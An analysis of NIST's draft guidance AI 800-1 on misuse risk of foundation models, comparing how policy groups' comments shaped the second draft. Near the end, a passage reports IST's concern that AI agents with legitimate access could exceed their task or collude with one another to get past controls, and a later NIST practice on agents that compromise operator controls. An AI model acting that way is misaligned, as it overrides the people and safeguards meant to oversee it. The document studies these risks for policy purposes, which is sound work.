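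Under the second draft, a developer could still delay the release indefinitely, which would protect the public just as well. But people tend to expect a delay to end. A manager who has promised investors a new model will find it easier to announce a postponement than a cancellation, and will then face pressure to set a date. NIST hasn't explained the deletion, which may have been a concession to industry or an editor's attempt to sound less severe.

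### What developers would disclose

Under either draft, the developer decides how much risk it tolerates, tests its own model and judges the results. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's word unless they can see some of this work, and Objective 7 covers what they would see.

In the first draft, NIST recommends regular public reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, the data used to build it, and how the company decides whether to release it. More detailed information would go to the independent recipients described earlier, who could hold the developer to account. They would include an auditor with a right to publish, but probably not a consultant who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

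NIST kept the public reports in the second draft and expanded some of them, which would now include the results of tests done after release as well as before, and developers' plans for improving safety. NIST also suggests aligning the reports with existing promises, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading companies made in Seoul in 2024. Schuett and colleagues had asked for the guidance to be compatible with those commitments.

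When NIST replaced the independent recipients with other companies in the supply chain, it also changed the practice's stated purpose from promoting accountability to advancing the science of AI safety. Accountability remains a general aim of Objective 7, but none of the objective's practices now calls for a recipient who could enforce it.

NIST also loosened its description of documentation, which may now be for "internal record-keeping" as well as for sharing. It says a developer may need to limit how it shares sensitive details, for instance by giving them only to "appropriate national security authorities".

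### Whether disclosure helps attackers

SIIA warned that public descriptions of misuse risks and safeguards could "serve as a roadmap for malicious behavior". It also expected companies to hesitate to publish information that might expose them to lawsuits.

The warning about attackers is reasonable for some details. If a company blocks any account that sends more than 500 similar messages in an hour and publishes that limit, a fraudster will stay under it. But the company could report that its filters caught 92% of the scam messages in a test, which would help customers compare models and help the fraudster very little.

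In its first draft, NIST told developers to share details of their safeguards only if doing so would not make the safeguards ineffective, and details of their tests only if doing so would not endanger the public. SIIA quotes both limits and calls the disclosure practice "overly broad", even though the limits are meant to prevent the problem it describes. Its criticism would be stronger if it said that NIST gives developers no method for deciding which details are dangerous.

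The concern about lawsuits is harder to deal with. The same report that helps a customer could also help a victim's lawyer by showing that the company knew its filters missed 8% of scams. A company might respond by improving its filters, or by testing them less. NIST can't protect developers from liability, and a company that could publish bad results without consequences would have less reason to prevent them.

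MIRI proposes that developers publish their documentation by default. They would first assess whether the information could be dangerous and, if so, share it only with limited groups such as regulators, auditors and security experts. This is close to what NIST's second draft allows in practice, except that MIRI would have developers justify secrecy. The draft lets them weigh the benefits of transparency against the risks and decide either way without explaining the decision to anyone.

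Schuett and colleagues want developers to publish policies stating what they will share, with whom, and what they will withhold. These policies wouldn't reveal any sensitive details, but they would let outsiders notice if a developer stopped reporting something. They also want developers to give some information directly to the government before a release. If a new model were about to make hackers much more capable, for example, officials could use the warning to strengthen cyber defences.

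NIST's mention of national security authorities only partly achieves this. NIST allows a company to restrict sensitive information to the government but doesn't ask the company to send a warning. An agency that receives the information may have to keep it secret and may have no power to make the company act on it. Confidential disclosure can help the government prepare, but it can't replace an independent critic who is free to speak publicly.

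### Incidents and near misses

The Center for Data Innovation asked for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after deployment. The first draft already included a practice on reporting incidents to AI incident databases, so the center may have wanted something more organised than voluntary reports to whichever database a developer chose. NIST's second draft did not create a central system. It still recommends sharing verified reports in a common format, but adds other model developers to the suggested recipients, so a company that discovered a new kind of scam could warn its competitors before they encountered it.

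Schuett and colleagues wanted the reports to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose a student persuades a chatbot to write working attack code, then reports the problem. Nobody is hurt, but a criminal could use the same trick. Investigators can learn as much from this event as from a real attack, and near misses are probably much more common.

NIST instead narrowed the heading of Practice 7.3, which covers "incidents and hazards" in the first draft but only misuse incidents in the second. The student's discovery could count as a hazard but is not clearly an incident of misuse. A developer following the second draft could still hear about it, because NIST extended the practice on internal reporting to include the public, but the developer would have less reason to tell anyone else.

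### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers can check a company's claims without relying on its reports, but trying to get past a model's safeguards usually violates the company's terms of service. In both drafts, NIST recommends that companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Those rules would explain how researchers should tell the company and the public about a flaw, and how the company would respond.

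The Center for AI Policy praised this proposal, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* also supported it. The federation has also proposed putting such protections into law. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy wanted outside researchers to have more resources, including test environments for AI agents.

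A law would give researchers more security than a company's promise. The company writes the reporting rules, so it could require researchers to stay silent until it had fixed a flaw, however long that took. It could also withdraw the promise after an embarrassing discovery. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, or another firm whose systems a researcher accidentally reaches while testing an agent.

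NIST left the safe harbour almost unchanged in the second draft, apart from adding the company's reporting rules and safe harbour policy to the suggested documentation. Outside researchers kept their protection, but NIST removed the independent recipients of detailed information from the guidance. Researchers can't replace those recipients, because someone with an ordinary account can show that a safeguard fails but can't find out whether the company knew about the failure when it released the model.

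## How commenters judged the second draft

On 20 January 2025, five days after NIST published the second draft, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance. NIST continued the consultation and, when it updated its announcement on 4 February, still invited comments until 15 March.

Second-round letters, or their senders' summaries, are online from at least four groups: the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Center for AI Policy, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). None of these groups sells models or exists to promote open ones, so their letters are poor evidence of whether NIST satisfied the companies and open-source groups that had complained about the first draft. Those commenters may have filed letters that are only in the federal docket. Some, including Hugging Face (2025), also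 responded that month to the government's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan.

The order's revocation made little visible difference to the four groups' arguments. In 2024, Johns Hopkins had used the order's wording to argue that US AISI needn't limit the guidance to misuse, but it didn't repeat that argument. It still maintains that large biological models meet the order's definition, which NIST had copied into its own glossary.

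In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) makes a business case for following the guidelines. It says it does so because they are voluntary, and doesn't mention the revocation. IST expects careful companies to face fewer lawsuits, sell more easily to the government, and attract better staff and more investment. It also cites a report by the consultancy Bain, in which organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work. That comparison doesn't show that the approach caused the profits, since well-run companies may be good at both.

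Industry addressed the change of government more directly outside the consultation. i2Coalition's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick* (2025), sent to the new Commerce Secretary on 10 March, accepted a shift in priorities towards security and economic growth. It warned that downsizing NIST would hurt the American AI industry's ability to lead.

### What the Center for AI Policy gained and lost

The Center for AI Policy offers the clearest test of the revision because it summarised its letters on both drafts. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the center says several changes match its earlier feedback, but it names only one, the added detail on timing.

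| Subject | Position on the first draft | Position on the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Wanted a roadmap showing when to carry out each practice | Pleased with the added detail |
| Documentation | Wanted NIST to say who should read it | Wants NIST to say what developers should share beyond their public reports |
| Risk thresholds | Praised them | Wants companies to decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it |
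| Whistleblowing | Praised the protections | Wants companies to promise not to retaliate against employees |
| Misalignment | Wanted similar guidelines, or an expansion of these | Wants a separate document |

The center asked NIST to restore thresholds, which it had praised six months earlier but NIST had since removed from the practices. A company should set its threshold before testing, because if it has already seen the results, it can always choose a limit just above them.

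The request about employees is smaller. NIST still recommends policies that "protect and reward" people who report problems with a model. But an employee who wanted to report a manager for cutting the tests short would also want to know that it was safe to do so.

The center also wants developers to report security incidents, not only confirmed misuse. If a thief has copied a model's weights but hasn't used them yet, there is no misuse to report under Practice 7.3, even though a warning would be most useful to other companies and the police at that point.

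The safety group's last request is for an appendix with examples of deployment at different levels of access and openness. Mozilla, an open-source group, had wanted something close to this, which it called "gradients of access", from the first draft. NIST had provided only a short passage on releasing models in stages.

### Who checks the developer, and who watches the users

CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* calls the second draft "a marked improvement". It praises the advice to the rest of the supply chain, the emphasis on empirical evidence, and the "more robust guidance" on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The last point is puzzling, because NIST had removed the first draft's explicit advice to weigh them.

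CDT's main request is that developers involve independent experts. NIST already tells developers to consider a red team's independence, but the experts who help predict a model's abilities or design its tests could all be employees. CDT wants developers to bring in outside experts for both tasks and for threat profiles, and to let independent evaluators examine the model before release. It accepts that developers may need to protect sensitive information when working with outsiders. Yet it doesn't object to NIST's removal of the independent recipients from Practice 7.2.

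CDT also thinks NIST should explain the purpose of each document it recommends. A threat profile for a company's security team might list the exact steps of an attack, while a hospital choosing a model needs to know which safeguards it must add itself. If a developer writes one vague document for both, it won't help either of them. CDT suggests that developers consult the intended readers and that hosting platforms set norms for documenting misuse risk, as Hugging Face has done for the summaries that accompany models.

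On monitoring, CDT wants a clearer warning against indiscriminate access to users' conversations. NIST does tell developers to maintain privacy, and suggests automated scans followed by human checks. CDT prefers techniques that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated information, and cites Anthropic's Clio as an example.

Such techniques could reveal that scams in a certain language are increasing. They are less useful for stopping a particular scammer, because the company has to identify an account to close it. They could also miss a lone user who asks a few questions about a pathogen. NIST's two-stage method intrudes more on privacy but is better suited to these cases, provided that staff read only the conversations the scan flags.

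### Measuring whether safeguards work

IST and Johns Hopkins independently noticed that developers may not know how well their safeguards work. In the Johns Hopkins center's comment, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this with uplift studies in which different groups of volunteers get versions of the model with different levels of protection.

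Suppose that 20% of volunteers complete a harmless laboratory task using only the internet, 50% with an unprotected model and 26% with a protected one. In this invented example, the unprotected model adds 30 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 24 of them, or four-fifths. Including the group with the protected model makes the study about 50% larger, and the result holds only if the volunteers are as good at evading safeguards as real attackers.

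IST concentrates on what happens after release. It drafted a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would:

- study the misuse they catch, the misuse they first miss and the reasons why mitigations fail;
- update their methods to close the gaps;
- share the lessons with others in the supply chain.

NIST already recommends periodic checks of detection systems in Practice 6.1. IST would extend these checks to the company's responses and mitigations. A company can't count the misuse it never notices, but it could get a partial estimate by opening 100 test accounts that behave like scammers and seeing how many its filters catch.

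### Agents, accidents and biological models

The four groups disagree most about how to handle unintended harms. CDT accepts leaving them out of the draft, as long as developers manage them using other guidance. The Center for AI Policy wants a complementary document on misalignment and loss of control. IST and Johns Hopkins want the draft itself to include more about unintended harm.

IST is concerned that when several AI agents act on one another's outputs, it becomes harder to trace a harmful result to the original deployer's intent, and so to decide who is liable. IST also wants NIST to treat a model as a possible insider threat, because an agent with legitimate access might exceed its task or collude with other agents to get past controls. It suggests putting this under Objective 6, on responding to misuse, although an agent that acts this way on its own isn't being misused by anyone.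 The practical advice might fit better under Objective 3, where NIST already recommends limiting insiders' access and requiring two people for sensitive actions.

Hanke and colleagues think the draft pays too little attention to honest researchers' mistakes. For example, a model might give someone instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. They infer that a significant share of the harm will be accidental, since most people use models for good purposes. NIST had added one sentence about such harm to its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, and they want this warning to be more prominent. They also want NIST to advise developers against making dangerous, transmissible agents as a test. NIST says only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes.

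Hanke and colleagues otherwise welcome the appendix. Their main complaint is that NIST still focuses mostly on language models. They think the largest specialised biological models should be explicitly in scope, since NIST itself expects new biological designs to come mainly from specialised biological models. They also want more tests of whether a language model can help a beginner use these models, which are hard for non-experts to operate. A language model that knew little about designing viruses could still be dangerous if it made such a tool easy to use.

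NIST later addressed runaway agents separately, publishing ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices cover near misses as well as incidents in which agents take significant actions that compromise the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take.

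ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* links the publication to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop. The Center for AI Policy had suggested roughly this kind of separate document, but there is no evidence that its letter led to the publication.

### Marginal risk, open models and the supply chain

NIST had presented marginal risk as one of its main updates, but CDT, IST and Johns Hopkins don't mention the term, and neither does the Center for AI Policy's summary. One of Johns Hopkins's arguments is still relevant to it. Hanke and colleagues want NIST to name the revival of extinct pathogens as a threat, partly because people have no natural immunity to them. They add that existing language models could already help revive these pathogens, since information and protocols are available.

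A developer assessing marginal risk could draw the opposite conclusion, because public protocols belong in the baseline and the model therefore adds less risk. The right conclusion depends on whether the model only repeats a protocol or helps a beginner carry it out.

The dispute over open models, which took up much of the first round, is almost absent from the letters on the second draft, probably because the people who had pressed it hardest didn't write them. In the published requests, no one asked NIST to discourage the release of weights or to expect less of developers who release them.

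The new supply-chain section pleased both groups that discussed it. CDT calls the recommendations "clear, actionable", which is generous, because NIST doesn't say who should act first when several companies could stop the same misuse. IST doesn't assess the section, but its criticism of NIST's lifecycle diagram raises a similar problem. NIST uses overlapping stages that need not follow in order, and IST thinks this makes it harder to match a measure to the right stage. It prefers seven stages:

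1. data collection and preprocessing
2. model architecture
3. training and evaluation
4. deployment
5. application
6. user interaction
7. monitoring and maintenance

The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, approves of NIST presenting the lifecycle as iterative. A developer that discovers a new scam after release may have to go back and retrain the model, so it can't treat the stages as a list to complete once. Separate stages would, however, help a firm that builds apps find the advice meant for it.

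### The AI Alliance's claim of influence

The AI Alliance says on its website that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", but does not say which ones. The following compares the main requests in its 2024 letter with the second draft.

| What the AI Alliance asked for | What NIST did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole supply chain and allocate responsibility | Added advice for eight groups, but no allocation | Partly |
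| Recommend research where safety protocols don't exist | Called methods "nascent" and advised developers to plan research on safeguards, but kept the practices | Partly |
| Use NTIA's marginal-risk standard | Put marginal risk in the scope section and Practice 1.3, without NTIA's weighing of benefits | Mostly |
| Present AI's benefits as well as its risks | Removed explicit advice to weigh them | No |
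| Avoid implying that models should be closed | Limited Objective 3 to cases where protection is necessary, in its title as well as its text | Mostly |
| Name the risk areas to focus on | Added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Yes |
| Provide a framework for measuring misuse risk | Added an appendix on measurement | Mostly |
| Recommend ways to collect feedback on open models | Added this to the table of safeguards | Yes |
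| Recommend bug bounties | Kept a practice that was already in the first draft | Already there |

The second draft's changes match many of the AI Alliance's recommendations, but this doesn't show that the AI Alliance caused them. Abbate and Lekas had also suggested a marginal-risk framework and criticised the narrow focus on developers. Jung recommended NTIA's approach in TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, and Mozilla wanted NIST to adapt the guidelines to open source. NIST credits only "a variety of stakeholders". The draft most clearly fails to follow the AI Alliance's recommendations on benefits, to which the group had devoted a whole section of its letter.

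### No final version

NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-1. In March 2026, NIST's web page for such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed the second public draft. As of December 2025, the latest event in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* was the close of the consultation on 15 March 2025. NIST may return to the subject in its incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency has considered adding a section on AI misuse and malfunction.
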